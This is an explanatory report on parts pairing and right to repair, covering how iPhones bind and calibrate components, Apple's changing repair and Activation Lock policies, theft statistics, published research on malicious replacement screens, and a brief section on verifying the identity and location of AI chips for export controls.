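# Right to Repair and Parts Pairing: From Phones to AI Chips

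## What it means to bind a component to a device

Parts pairing uses software to recognize a product's components by a unique identifier, and often to treat unexpected ones differently. Printer makers adopted it early, with chips in their ink cartridges. Makers of phones, games consoles, chainsaws and cars have followed, according to 9to5Mac's *Parts pairing looks set to be Apple’s next right to repair battle*.

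Writers do not quite agree on what "parts pairing" covers. Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024), a white paper on the company's approach to repair, uses the term only for identifying parts. 404 Media's *Apple Announces Half Measure to Make iPhones More Repairable* defines it by its effect: a part from another phone or another maker will not fully work until an Apple Store or an authorized shop pairs it. Both definitions describe real practices, because software can identify a part without restricting it, or identify it and disable some function.

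The dispute over pairing is part of the wider right-to-repair movement. Its supporters want owners and independent repair providers (shops that have no authorization agreement with the manufacturer) to be able to fix a product without going back to the company that made it. They ask for parts, tools and documentation, and for an end to software that locks out replacement parts. The Repair Association's *Learn About the Right to Repair* covers much the same issues. Eight US states had passed repair laws by late August 2026, according to Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026).

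### A swap between two identical phones

iFixit's *iPhone 14 Parts Pairing Results* shows the problem clearly. Staff at iFixit, which sells repair parts and admits it has a stake in the matter, moved components one at a time between two base-model iPhone 14s. The screens were Apple's own and worked in either phone. But after the swap, automatic brightness and True Tone, which matches the display's colors to the light in the room, stopped working, and a warning about genuine parts appeared. Speakers and vibration motors worked normally after being moved.

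When two iPhones swap screens, the warning appears on both phones, according to an answer on iFixit's forum, *screen swap between 2 iPhones*. In iFixit's *iPhone 15 Parts Pairing Testing*, Face ID and the front camera still worked after a screen swap, but the True Tone option was missing and the screen failed to dim inside a dark box. On the 15 Pro Max, the same swap also stopped Face ID, 9to5Mac reports.

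Both screens are electrically sound, but each has an identifier that doesn't match the one stored in its new phone. According to iFixit, the phone's main chip keeps the identifiers of the phone's components in a protected area of memory, which only Apple's service software can rewrite. The phone reads each part's identifier and compares it with the stored one.

That stored entry is an example of a binding, which is the record, or in some designs the shared secret, that ties a particular component to a particular device or owner. Creating the binding for the first time is called enrollment, and creating it again after a repair, replacement or resale is called re-enrollment. Much of the dispute over pairing is about who may re-enroll a component.

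### From a serial number to a key

A serial number is weak proof of identity because anyone who can read it can copy it. According to *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019), a forger can ultimately counterfeit even numbers on metal plates or etched into the casing, though with more effort. Numbers stored in a memory chip are not obviously safer. iFixit notes that phone repairers already have programming tools that restore True Tone after a screen swap, which suggests that outsiders can rewrite at least some of the data involved.

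An identity key is harder to copy. It is a secret key that the component holds and uses to sign messages. Anyone with the mathematically paired public key can check those signatures but cannot produce them. DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing business computers. Its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) describes how components in these computers sign and check messages this way. The paper recommends that a component generate its own key pair where it can, so that the secret key is never visible outside the component.

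A public key doesn't by itself show which component it belongs to, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given component. Under the DMTF standard, the certificate can also include the maker, product and serial number, which the signature then covers. Manufacturers usually sign certificates in a chain, where the root's secret key signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate's secret key signs the component's certificate. This lets them keep the root's secret key offline and makes it easier to revoke an identity or certificate, which means declaring that it should no longer be trusted.

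Suppose a device wants to check a newly fitted part. Call the part's secret key *sk* and its public key *pk*.

1. The device fetches the part's certificate and checks every signature in the chain, up to a root certificate that it already trusts. This gives it *pk*.
2. It generates a fresh random number *r*, the challenge, and sends it to the part.
3. The part computes a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *r*), and returns it.
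4. The device computes Verify(*pk*, *r*, *s*). The result is "valid" only if the signer held the *sk* that matches *pk*.

DMTF stresses that checking the certificate is not enough on its own, because a certificate is not secret and a counterfeit part could carry a copy of a real one. The counterfeit would still fail the challenge because it lacks *sk*. The random number must be new each time, or an attacker could record a valid answer and replay it. With a 128-bit challenge, the chance that a given recorded answer fits the next challenge is 1 in 2^128.

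The general name for this is a challenge-response protocol. *Challenge-Response Protocol*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, also covers a version without public keys, in which both sides hold the same secret and the part combines it with the challenge. According to NIST's *Entity Authentication Using Public Key Cryptography*, the main advantage of signatures over that version is that the parties don't need to share a secret. This matters a great deal for repair, because a secret shared by only one phone and one screen already binds them, whereas a certificate lets any phone check any screen.

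In the DMTF design, changing a component's key pair invalidates the certificates that depend on it, so a component counts as a different one when checked if the chip holding its key has been replaced. A component can also store up to eight certificate chains for the same key. The manufacturer fills the first slot, and an administrator can claim ownership of the component by installing their own chain in another, which allows someone other than the manufacturer to vouch for the part.

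The proof establishes only that the part holds a certain key, so a worn-out battery could pass it. The same protocol supports attestation, in which the component also signs a report on its firmware, but DMTF warns that the result is only as trustworthy as the software that produces it. The four steps do not describe the iPhone, which compares stored identifiers, according to iFixit. Data-center equipment follows the steps more closely. NVIDIA (2025) lists the certificate and challenge commands among those its devices support.

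### Genuine, and in the right place

A valid answer to the challenge shows that the part is genuine, in the sense that the manufacturer vouches for its key. Only the binding can show whether the part belongs in this particular device.

| Part in the device | Is it genuine? | Does it belong here? |
|---|---|---|
| The part from the factory | Yes | Yes |
| A new original part, before re-enrollment | Yes | Not yet |
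| An original part from another device | Yes | No |
| A third-party part | No | No |

The swapped screens, in the third row, are genuine and fail only because each phone's record lists a different screen. A third-party screen fails both checks because it has no certificate from the phone's manufacturer and no entry in the phone's record.

The bottom row is partly a matter of choice, though. The mathematics allows a device to enroll a part from another manufacturer and record the part's origin. Such a part would belong in the device without being genuine. A manufacturer can also relax one test and keep the other. When Apple announced in 2024 that it would accept used original parts, 404 Media objected that aftermarket parts would still be excluded.

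On-screen labels do not always tell an owner whether a part is genuine. According to Apple's *About genuine iPhone displays*, the label "Unknown" may mean that a display is not Apple's, that nobody has "verified and linked" it to the phone after the repair, or that it is malfunctioning.

### Calibration and the owner's lock

Faults after a swap can come from missing calibration as well as from identity checks. Calibration adjusts a component's settings to the device it sits in. Displays and light sensors vary slightly when they leave the factory, so Apple measures each pair and keeps the data on its servers. According to Apple, a phone without the data for its particular display cannot interpret its light sensor's readings, and True Tone and automatic brightness suffer. By this account, the swapped iPhone 14 screens lost features because the phones lacked these measurements. iFixit calls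 this loss an artificial barrier.

Both explanations can be partly right. A screen swap alone cannot show whether the phone lacks the data or lacks permission to use it. Apple later released its Repair Assistant software, which lets iPhone 15 owners calibrate a part from another identical phone and recover nearly all functionality, as iFixit's *An Update on iPhone Repairability Scores* reports. So a donor part can work once the software allows it. In its 2024 paper, Apple writes that it disables True Tone on third-party displays because it cannot apply a default calibration to them. It also writes that users would be able to turn True Tone on with these displays later that year, at whatever quality the part could provide. Some of the lost functionality therefore resulted from Apple's decision about what quality to allow.

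Apple's Activation Lock is an owner's lock, which lets the owner of a phone make it useless to a thief. The lock is separate from whether a part is genuine or works, so a genuine part in perfect order can still be locked. The two get confused because Apple extended the lock to individual parts and enforces it through calibration. If a supported part comes from a phone with Activation Lock or Lost Mode on, the new phone restricts calibration for that part.

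Keeping the terms apart matters in practice because the remedies differ. Supplying the right data fixes a calibration fault, and re-enrollment fixes a mismatch in the binding. Removing a lock normally requires the previous owner, who may have forgotten about it years ago. According to PhoneArena, the refurbisher John Bumstead argues that extending the lock to parts makes every component of a locked phone useless for repairs.

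### What a device can do about a mismatch

Cryptography can establish that a part is not the expected one, but it does not determine what happens next. DMTF leaves that to the policy of whoever runs the check. Its example responses to a component with an unfamiliar root certificate include issuing a warning and quarantining the component.

The mildest response is to record the change and do nothing else. An iPhone's settings, for example, include a repair history where the owner or a later buyer can see which parts have been replaced.

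A device can also warn the user about a part. A phone with an "Unknown" part displays a notification at the first unlock after the repair and again five days later, according to Apple's *iPhone Parts and Service History*. The part keeps working, but Apple acknowledges that an "Unknown" part may affect the phone's trade-in value, and a customer who sees the warning may well blame the repair shop.

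Reduced function is harsher, because only some of the part's features work. Swapped iPhone 14 batteries powered the phone without showing their health data. In iFixit's *iPhone 17e Teardown Reveals an Upgrade 16e Owners Can Actually Use*, a front camera moved between the 16e and 17e still took photographs, but Face ID stayed off. Apple maintains that it disables third-party parts only where biometric security is at stake, yet it also describes disabling True Tone on third-party displays. These statements are consistent only if disabling a feature does not count as disabling the part.

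In the most restrictive cases, the device won't work at all or won't work with the part. The front camera in the iPhone 14 swap stopped working. 9to5Mac recounts that printers have failed to print from a refilled cartridge because the chip still reported it as empty, and Husqvarna chainsaws need a dealer to authenticate the firmware on new parts.

A manufacturer can also move a product along this scale after selling it. When iFixit swapped screens between iPhone 11s that were only days old, a warning appeared under the final version of iOS 13.1 but not under iOS 13.0 or the test version of 13.1.

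### When the identity serves a public rule

The identity of a part in a phone serves the owner or the manufacturer, but the same kind of identity can also serve a government. Accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are subject to American export controls, and officials who enforce those controls need to know where each chip is. An accelerator has a governance identity when someone uses its identity to enforce public rules like these or check compliance with them, and not only to serve its owner.

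A current case is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI computing power. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips.

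For AI chips, the relevant binding ties a chip to a customer and a place, and an outside auditor wants to verify it. A missing or unfamiliar chip may be a sign of smuggling, or it may mean that a technician replaced a failed board and nobody updated the record.

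## How Apple pairs parts and admits replacements

An unfamiliar part in an iPhone usually comes from an ordinary repair, but it may be stolen or planted by a spy. An unfamiliar chip in a data center is equally ambiguous. Apple has changed its response to unfamiliar parts several times since it put fingerprint sensors into iPhones in 2013, and it still treats a sensor very differently from a battery.

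### The fingerprint sensor and Error 53

Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, is bound to the phone more tightly than a screen or battery. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor separate from the main one, matches the fingerprints, but each scan has to pass through the main processor to reach it. *Biometric security*, part of Apple's Platform Security guide, explains how the sensor and the Secure Enclave protect the scan on the way.

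1. At the factory, Apple puts the same secret key into one sensor and one Secure Enclave. Every such pair gets a different random key.
2. To start a session, each side generates a random key of its own and sends it to the other, encrypted under the shared key.
3. Those two random keys establish a session key.
4. The sensor encrypts the scan with the session key, in a mode that also reveals tampering. The main processor forwards the result but cannot read it.

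A sensor from another iPhone, genuine or not, fails at the second step because it holds a different shared key. The design has changed little over the years. MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) quotes almost the same description.

In early 2016, owners of iPhone 6 models found that an iOS update had left their phones dead, showing only the message "Error 53". Many had paid an independent shop to replace the home button, which contains the fingerprint sensor. The update checked whether the sensor matched the phone's Secure Enclave and stopped if it didn't. Apple at first defended the check as protection against fraudulent sensors. Within weeks it apologized, released a version of iOS that revived the phones, and said the check was a factory test never meant to affect customers. Touch ID stayed off on the repaired phones. In 2018 an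 Australian court fined Apple A$9 million for telling customers that they had lost their right to a remedy because of a third-party repair.

The shared key explains why Touch ID stopped working after these repairs, but not why the whole phone did. Apple's own fix showed that a phone could still work with a passcode while the unmatched sensor was switched off.

The cryptography also allows sensors to be paired outside the factory. *Biometric security* also covers Touch ID sensors in separate accessories, which pair securely with a Mac's Secure Enclave. Apple sells keyboards with these sensors on their own and can't know which Mac a buyer has, so the pairing must happen after the keyboard leaves the factory. Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* now lists Touch ID among the iPhone parts that owners can finish replacing with the company's software. The security guide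 doesn't explain how a new sensor gets its shared key at that point.

Apple provides less support for used fingerprint sensors. It supports parts from other phones only on the iPhone 15 and later, which excludes the older models with home buttons. In *Parts Support for iPhone*, Apple reserves the right to disable the fingerprint function of third-party sensors but promises that the button will still work as a button.

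### The face sensor

Face ID depends on the front camera assembly, which Apple calls TrueDepth. The assembly projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and captures a series of depth maps and infrared images, which are digitally signed and sent to the Secure Enclave. To make spoofing harder, the camera also randomizes the order of the captures and projects a pattern specific to the device.

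Presumably, then, a phone has to be configured for a new camera so that it accepts the right signature and checks for the right pattern. Apple gives less detail about this in its guide than it does about Touch ID, and doesn't say where the signing key is stored or how a phone is set up to trust a replacement.

Whether a used front camera can restore Face ID depends on the iPhone model. On the iPhone 15 family, Apple warns that the owner may need to restore the phone to factory settings just to take pictures with a used front camera. On the iPhone 16 and 17 families, Apple fully supports the part if the owner runs Repair Assistant to turn on Face ID. Apple says a third-party camera can take pictures, but Face ID may stay off.

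That support covers whole camera assemblies, but many repairs replace only one component. Rossmann Group's *iOS 18 and the Ongoing Battle with Parts Pairing* describes an iPhone that rejected a working flood illuminator, the infrared lamp that lights the face, from another iPhone. Updating the phone from iOS 17.5 to iOS 18 made no difference. This is a single repair, but it used an original Apple part, so a low-quality copy did not cause the problem.

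The security case for pairing parts is strongest for biometric sensors, because a malicious sensor might help someone get into the phone. It is much weaker for screens and batteries.

### Displays, batteries and rear cameras up to the iPhone 15

Displays, batteries and rear cameras are paired more loosely. Their pairing relies on the stored identifiers and Apple's calibration data, and nothing in Apple's repair documents suggests that these parts need a shared secret to run at all. Apple therefore largely decides how much of a swapped part works, and it has changed that decision more than once.

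In 2020 iFixit found that the iPhone 12's rear camera did not work properly after a swap between two of these phones. A leaked service document indicated that repairers would need Apple's own System Configuration software to complete the repair. iFixit objected that a camera is not a security component. Cameras break often, and repairers can salvage them from phones that are otherwise dead. MacRumors' *iPhone 12 Camera Repairs Require Apple's Proprietary System Configuration Tool* (2020) reports that iFixit thought a software fix was unlikely.

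iFixit was too pessimistic. An iOS update soon made the swapped cameras appear fully functional, but with a warning attached. As iFixit's *The New Important iPhone Camera Message Is Another Bad Omen* recounts, the message stayed on the lock screen for four days, moved to the first page of the settings, and then remained in the "About" section for good. There is a reasonable argument for such a notice, because someone buying a used phone would like to know what is inside it. A four-day notice on the lock screen does little for that buyer, though.

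Apple began selling parts to the public in 2022 through its Self Service Repair program. iFixit reports that for the first two years, customers had to contact Apple's support staff by chat or phone and provide the phone's identification number and the part's invoice before the staff would pair the part. A screen from a broken phone came with no Apple invoice, so anyone reusing one had no way to complete the repair.

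The iPhone 15 was probably the low point. iFixit found that about half a dozen of its parts lost some function when replaced without Apple's help. The main speaker and the vibration motor still worked after a swap, but a replacement wireless charging coil made an iPhone 15 Pro Max crash and restart every few minutes, according to HotHardware's *iPhone 15 Pro Max Slammed In Teardown Analysis*. A replacement LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser light, made the camera app crash after loading.

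Phone restarts have no obvious security benefit. Missing calibration or bugs may explain some of these faults, but an independent repairer could not fix any of them.

### The change of policy in 2024

Apple (2024) announced in April that owners and independent shops would be able to repair iPhones with original parts from other iPhones. These parts would benefit from their original factory calibration, just as new ones do, and calibration would take place on the phone after the repair. Buyers would no longer have to give a phone's serial number when ordering a part, unless the repair involved the logic board, the main circuit board that carries the processor. Later iPhones would support used biometric sensors.

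Apple kept pairing, which it called critical to privacy, security and safety. It attributed the new policy to two years of engineering work. iFixit gave more weight to the law, since Oregon and Colorado had just restricted pairing. Both may have contributed, and the timing doesn't establish the cause.

iFixit welcomed the change but thought that it didn't go far enough. Aftermarket parts were still left out, which Apple partly addressed in its June 2024 white paper with the promise on True Tone and a similar one about batteries. An iPhone would show battery health figures for a third-party battery, iMore's *4 things Apple just revealed about repairing iPhones* reports, together with a notice that Apple cannot verify them.

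Showing the figures with a caveat is better than hiding them, because even a doubtful reading tells the owner something, and Apple doesn't have to vouch for a third-party battery. In *Apple Finally Promises to Enable Third-Party Parts, Mostly*, iFixit argued that removing True Tone and battery health plainly amounted to disabling the parts' functions, and said it would wait to see whether Apple kept its word.

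### How Repair Assistant finishes a repair

Apple delivered on-device calibration in September 2024 with Repair Assistant, a tool in iOS 18 that replaced the chat with Apple's staff. A repair with it goes roughly as follows.

1. The repairer fits the part, charges the phone above 20 percent, connects it to Wi-Fi and installs the latest version of iOS.
2. The phone notices the change and shows "Finish Repair" beside the part in its service history.
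3. The repairer taps "Restart & Finish Repair", and the phone restarts in a diagnostic mode.
4. The phone contacts Apple's servers, which hold the part's calibration data.
5. The phone retrieves and installs that data. Some parts need a further procedure, such as a camera calibration of about five minutes on the iPhone 16 Pro Max.
6. The service history then labels the part "Genuine" if it was new or "Used" if it came from another iPhone.

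Apple describes what the owner sees and where the data comes from, but the messages in the fourth step have to be inferred. Each part has its own calibration data, so the phone must send something that identifies the part. Apple must then find the matching record, and at some point the phone receives information on whether the part came from a device that its owner has locked. Apple returns either the calibration data or an error. It also keeps the service history as part of its own information about the phone, so both Apple and the owner have a record of the repair.

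Apple's factory records have no entry for a third-party part, so Repair Assistant has nothing to fetch for it. The part can still run with whatever default settings Apple allows.

If the phone can't reach the server, the repair stays unfinished. Most models still work, though the new part performs less well than it could, and Face ID or Touch ID stays off if the repair involved its sensor. Apple advises checking the connection, trying again, and then trying another part, but it offers no offline method. Even a repairer with two identical iPhones and every necessary tool can't finish the job without Apple's servers, and this will matter more as the phones age.

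iFixit tested the first release by swapping the logic boards of two iPhone 15 Pros and, separately, of two ordinary iPhone 15s. From the logic board's point of view, this replaces every other part in the phone at once. It went badly on the Pros. One phone failed to restart twice because of a network error, and then restarted again and again whenever the technician tried to calibrate a part. Putting the original board back cured everything, which is not an option for someone with a broken phone.

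The ordinary iPhone 15s also ran into network errors. iFixit's engineer suspected the office Wi-Fi, which required users to log in through a web page, and the back glass and rear camera calibrated properly on a different network. (Apple now states in its instructions that such login networks don't work.) The display and battery were locked to an Apple account and worked after the engineer signed in. The engineer could not calibrate Face ID, and the front camera showed a blank image.

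These were mostly early bugs. iFixit later raised the iPhone 15's repairability score from 4 to 7 out of 10, but did not raise the scores of the iPhone 12, 13 and 14. Owners of those older models no longer had to call Apple after fitting a part bought from the company, but iFixit found that harvested and aftermarket parts still did not fully work.

The iPhone 16 Pro did better again. iFixit reports in *More Modular Than Ever Before* that swapping the whole camera assembly was nearly painless with Repair Assistant, apart from a few network errors on the Pro Max. The LiDAR sensor had become a separate unit, and one from a Pro Max worked in a Pro immediately, with no calibration. The same kind of swap had crashed the camera app a year earlier. This shows that Apple can build a LiDAR sensor that needs no pairing, but it doesn't prove that the earlier failure was deliberate, because the hardware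 had changed in between. At the time, iFixit had not tried third-party parts.

### Parts from a locked phone

iFixit's locked display and battery were the result of the other half of the April 2024 announcement, which extended Activation Lock to parts. On a whole phone, the lock takes effect during setup. The phone asks an Apple server for an activation certificate, as Apple's *Activation Lock security* explains, and setup can't continue without one. If the phone is locked, the user must enter the account details of the person who locked it.

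Parts have no setup process of their own, so Apple attached the lock to calibration. When Repair Assistant detects a part from a locked phone, it shows "Locked To Owner" and asks for the previous owner's account details, according to Android Authority. The lock comes with Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, so the owner doesn't have to turn it on for each part.

The best option for a repairer with such a part is to reach the previous owner, who can release it remotely by turning off Lost Mode and removing the old phone from their account. The repairer can also ignore the message and use the part uncalibrated. The Mac Observer's *How To Use Activation Lock for Parts on iOS 18* notes that this means doing without features such as True Tone, battery health or Face ID, depending on the part. Apple says it also won't service a locked part under warranty or accept the phone for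 trade-in. Otherwise, the repairer has to find a different part.

Apple's reason is that a thief who can't sell a locked phone whole may sell it in pieces. Refurbishers don't dispute this, but they complain that most of the locked phones they see come from people who sold or donated them and forgot to turn the lock off. iFixit describes recyclers receiving piles of working devices that they can only shred. Bumstead's complaint that the lock makes every part of such a phone unusable is slightly overstated for screens and batteries, which still work with reduced functionality, but about right for a Face ID camera.

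Apple's servers cannot distinguish a stolen phone from a forgotten one. In iFixit's test, the lock appeared even though the same person owned both phones. Signing in removed it within moments, but a shop that buys broken phones in bulk cannot ask the previous owners to sign in.

### The position in late 2026

Apple has kept widening access to parts and manuals. It published repair manuals for the new iPhone Duo on launch day (Mehrotra, 2026, *Apple quietly hopes to end the gizmo right-to-repair war*) and began selling parts for the iPhone 18 Pro on October 20 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple now selling repair parts for iPhone 18 Pro*). Pairing had also seemed to be easing. AppleInsider's *iPhone Air teardown shows how Apple pulled off the thin design* found that the iPhone Air still used it, though apparently less strictly.

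For recent iPhones, a new original part should work fully once Repair Assistant has finished. The table shows what happens with the alternatives.

| Part | What ties it to the phone | Used original | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch ID sensor | A key shared with the Secure Enclave | No support on older home-button iPhones | Fingerprint function may be off |
| Face ID camera | Signed face data and a device-specific pattern | Face ID works on iPhone 16 and 17 after Repair Assistant | Takes pictures, but Face ID may be off |
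| Display | Stored identifier; calibration data held by Apple | Full function from iPhone 15 on | Works, with "Unknown" label and possibly poorer True Tone |
| Battery | Stored identifier; calibration data held by Apple | Works, but Apple advises against reusing glued batteries | Works, with unverified health figures |
| Rear camera | Stored identifier; calibration data held by Apple | Full function from iPhone 15 on, with a stricter rule on iPhone 18 Pro | Works as well as the part allows; unclear on iPhone 18 Pro |

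The entries for third-party parts are based mostly on Apple's stated policy, though independent tests would be better evidence. Apple's warranty does not cover used or third-party parts. Apple treats used logic boards differently from other used parts. It labels them "Unverified", and the phone may lose features such as Apple Pay.

The iPhone 18 Pro goes against the trend, because its camera won't work after a replacement until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone, according to Apple's current instructions. For the previous model, Apple's *iPhone 17 Pro Camera* only recommends running Repair Assistant after a camera replacement. On every other iPhone, an unfinished camera repair at worst leaves the camera working less well.

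Apple doesn't give a reason in its instructions, but the new hardware suggests two. *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye* (Chamberlain, 2026) reports that the main camera now has a variable aperture made of six blades, each about as thin as a human hair. Such a fine mechanism may well need careful calibration. The Next Web's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture* reports that the camera's sensor also signs every pixel cryptographically, so Apple may want to know exactly which sensor is signing them. This second reason would weaken iFixit's old objection that a camera is not a security component. But neither reason obviously requires stopping the camera from taking any pictures, since the phone could take ordinary unsigned ones.

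The new rule also seems to conflict with Apple's promise that third-party parts, such as cameras, will keep working. A third-party camera has no factory calibration data for Repair Assistant to retrieve. Restoring the phone might get around this, but Apple doesn't say whether it does. Apple also doesn't say whether restoring would work for a used camera from a locked iPhone 18 Pro.

iPads now follow much the same rules as iPhones. Apple (2025) opened Self Service Repair to them in May of that year, and Repair Assistant works on the iPad Pro with M4 or M5 chips, the iPad Air from the M2 on, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro and the iPad with the A16. Owners can reuse parts from an identical model, though the tool covers fewer kinds of part than it does on an iPhone. On the iPad Air, for instance, it handles only two.

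Macs are further behind iPhones and iPads, or at least their status is less clear. Repair Assistant did not cover MacBooks when iFixit tested it in 2024, and Apple's current instructions for the tool still mention only iPhones and iPads. Apple did add the M3 MacBook Pro and iMac to Self Service Repair, along with diagnostic software and an update to System Configuration (Apple, 2024), and since October 2026 it has sold parts for the latest Mac Studio and Mac mini. These changes help people who buy new parts from Apple much more than refurbishers who want to build one working MacBook from two broken ones.

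## What pairing protects and what it costs

A refurbisher who builds one working phone from two broken ones is using the manufacturer's own parts, and usually hasn't stolen them. If pairing interferes with this kind of repair, it needs a good reason. Manufacturers say that pairing deters theft, protects fingerprint and face data, keeps out dangerous parts (mainly batteries), and exposes counterfeits. All four reasons are plausible, but they call for different checks, and some call for a much milder response than disabling some of the phone's functions.

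### Theft and the first activation locks

Activation locks are meant to reduce how much a thief can get for a phone, whether sold whole or for parts. The best-known figures are for the lock on whole phones, which Apple introduced in September 2013.

In the following 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York, and smartphone theft in London halved, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015). The figures came from officials in the three cities who had been campaigning for laws requiring such locks. SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* gives a different period for the American figures, January 2013 to December 2014. If that is right, the baseline may include months when the lock already existed.

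The officials compared counts over time without a control group, but other phone brands offer a rough comparison. Robberies of all mobile phones fell by only 16 percent in New York and 27 percent in San Francisco, according to SC Magazine. Earlier San Francisco police figures showed thefts of Apple phones down 38 percent and thefts of Samsung phones up 12 percent. Better policing alone should have reduced both. Some thieves may have switched brands, although Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, argued that the change barely reduced the iPhone's popularity with thieves.

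The results were weaker elsewhere. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* cites police data, collected by the Wall Street Journal, showing that iPhone thefts fell 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin but rose 32 percent in Seattle. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, suggested that the results were weaker because older iPhones did not have the lock on by default, some thieves thought they could defeat it, and a locked phone might still sell for parts.

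British researchers tried a more careful design. The problem with raw counts is that a popular phone will appear often in theft reports even if no thief prefers it. Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) therefore introduced a Mobile Phone Theft Ratio:

ratio = (model's share of thefts where the thief probably targeted the phone) ÷ (model's share of thefts where the thief probably did not)

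A model's ratio is its share of snatched phones divided by its share of phones taken along with other belongings in burglaries. If a model made up 30 percent of snatched phones and 15 percent of burgled ones, its ratio would be 2. The Behavioural Insights Team, which worked on the paper with the Home Office, says this analysis was the first to quantify the benefit of manufacturers' security features. But the data run only from August 2012 to January 2014, so they cover about four months of Activation Lock and can't show whether thieves adapted to it.

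### The trade in stolen parts since 2024

Thieves seem to have adapted. A Metropolitan Police officer told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that Londoners reported about 80,000 stolen smartphones in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023, and that about 80 percent were Apple's. A stolen phone sold on the street for £300 to £400, even though over 90 percent of Apple's British users had Find My enabled, which turns on Activation Lock.

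Apple's explanation is the trade in parts. Its *Written Evidence* (2025) to the same committee says that a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more than the phone, and that genuine parts sell for more than counterfeits. That was its reason for extending the lock to parts in autumn 2024. Some reporting from China supports this account. 6abc's *Stolen iPhones being tracked to black market in China* quotes a man with long experience of the Shenzhen markets, who said stolen iPhones could "really only sell for scrap parts these days". MacRumors' *How Stolen iPhones Travel From Western Streets to Chinese Markets* (2025) reports that traders in one Shenzhen building admitted that even remotely locked phones have a market price.

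Police evidence suggests that many stolen phones are still sold whole. Officers told the committee that around 75 percent of the exported phones in their sample had later reconnected abroad. In a separate analysis of 4,177 stolen iPhones, 70 percent had Activation Lock on and 84 percent later connected to Apple's network, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*. At least 54 percent were therefore both locked and later online.

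A connection is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because it shows only that the board with the modem was working. The rest of the phone may have gone elsewhere, and a failed attempt to activate a locked phone might also count as a connection. The police acknowledged that they were still working with Apple to understand the data. Even so, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had the stronger argument. BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* reports her complaint that the companies insisted, without producing any evidence, that phones were broken up for parts.

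How much a lock on parts can achieve depends on this split. Suppose that a dealer resells a fraction *q* of stolen phones whole at price *W*, and strips the rest for parts worth *P*. The average stolen phone is then worth

*V* = *qW* + (1 − *q*)*P*

If *q* is 0.75 and *P* is about equal to *W*, halving the value of parts lowers *V* by only an eighth. Halving *W* would lower it by three eighths, or by less if dealers responded by stripping more phones, as they would. Apple's representative, Gary Davis, made this point when the MPs pressed him to block stolen phones by the IMEI, the modem's serial number. He said that blocking whole phones and ignoring parts would leave criminals with an incentive. Davis was right, but his point supports blocking both phones and parts.

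Phone thefts in London have fallen since Apple locked parts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft* reports 81,365 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,391 in 2025, a drop of 12 percent. Davis suggested in June 2025, after an early decline, that Apple's measures might be starting to work. The police credit their own crackdown, and the uneven decline across the city supports their claim, since a lock on every recent iPhone should have worked about as well in one borough as in another. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* reports that offences across London fell by 6,700, or 20.6 percent, in the first five months of 2026. Westminster, where officers had concentrated their efforts, accounted for about 4,500 of that reduction, and theft there fell by 45.8 percent. In the rest of the city, the fall was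 roughly 10 percent.

So the lock on parts may have contributed something, but nobody has isolated its effect. Apple has made another worldwide change to its security system and started sharing data on stolen phones with the London police, which will make the causes even harder to separate. A better test would compare the prices of parts that the lock covers with those of parts it doesn't, before and after autumn 2024.

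A theft check can restrict only parts from devices whose owners have reported them lost or stolen. Apple's present rule also restricts parts from phones whose owners sold them and forgot to turn off the lock. Limiting the rule to phones in Lost Mode would spare most of those. It would miss phones stolen from people who never turn on Lost Mode, but turning it on a few hours late would seldom matter. One MP on the committee had tracked a stolen phone to Algeria, and even that quick journey took up to two days.

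A warning alone would be even milder. Apple expects customers who see one to question the seller or contact the authorities. Honest buyers might do that, but a dealer who knowingly buys stolen parts will not. The theft argument therefore supports some loss of function for parts that really are stolen.

### Malicious parts and biometric data

A rigged fingerprint or face sensor could help an attacker get into a phone, but the most instructive demonstration of a malicious part used a touchscreen. In *Shattered Trust*, a 2017 paper from Ben-Gurion University, Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues placed a cheap microcontroller on the line between the touchscreen's electronics and the main processor of a Huawei Nexus 6P running standard Android. They assumed that the rest of the phone had not been tampered with and that the repairer who fitted the screen did not know it was malicious.

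Some of their attacks didn't require a software flaw. The rigged screen could record touches, including passwords and unlock patterns, and generate its own. This let it install apps, grant them permissions, or alter a web address as the user typed it so that the browser opened a fraudulent site. Other attacks sent malformed data to exploit flaws in the driver, the software through which the phone communicates with the screen, and take control of the operating system's core. The malicious code ran outside the main processor, so antivirus software couldn't detect it. A factory reset didn't remove it either. The researchers then adapted the method to a touch controller from a second manufacturer.

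Shwartz and colleagues estimated that 400 million phones had replacement screens by assuming that owners of 20 percent of the world's 2 billion smartphones had replaced them. The survey they cite found that 21 percent of owners were using a phone with a cracked screen, not that they had replaced the screen. The 400 million figure is also an estimate of phones with unvetted screens, not malicious ones. The researchers built their attack in a laboratory, on a version of Android that is long out of date.

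Software updates can fix flaws in drivers, but they can't as easily stop a screen from sending false touches, because a phone has to accept touches from its screen. This makes the screen more important to security than it looks and weakens the usual view that only the biometric sensors matter.

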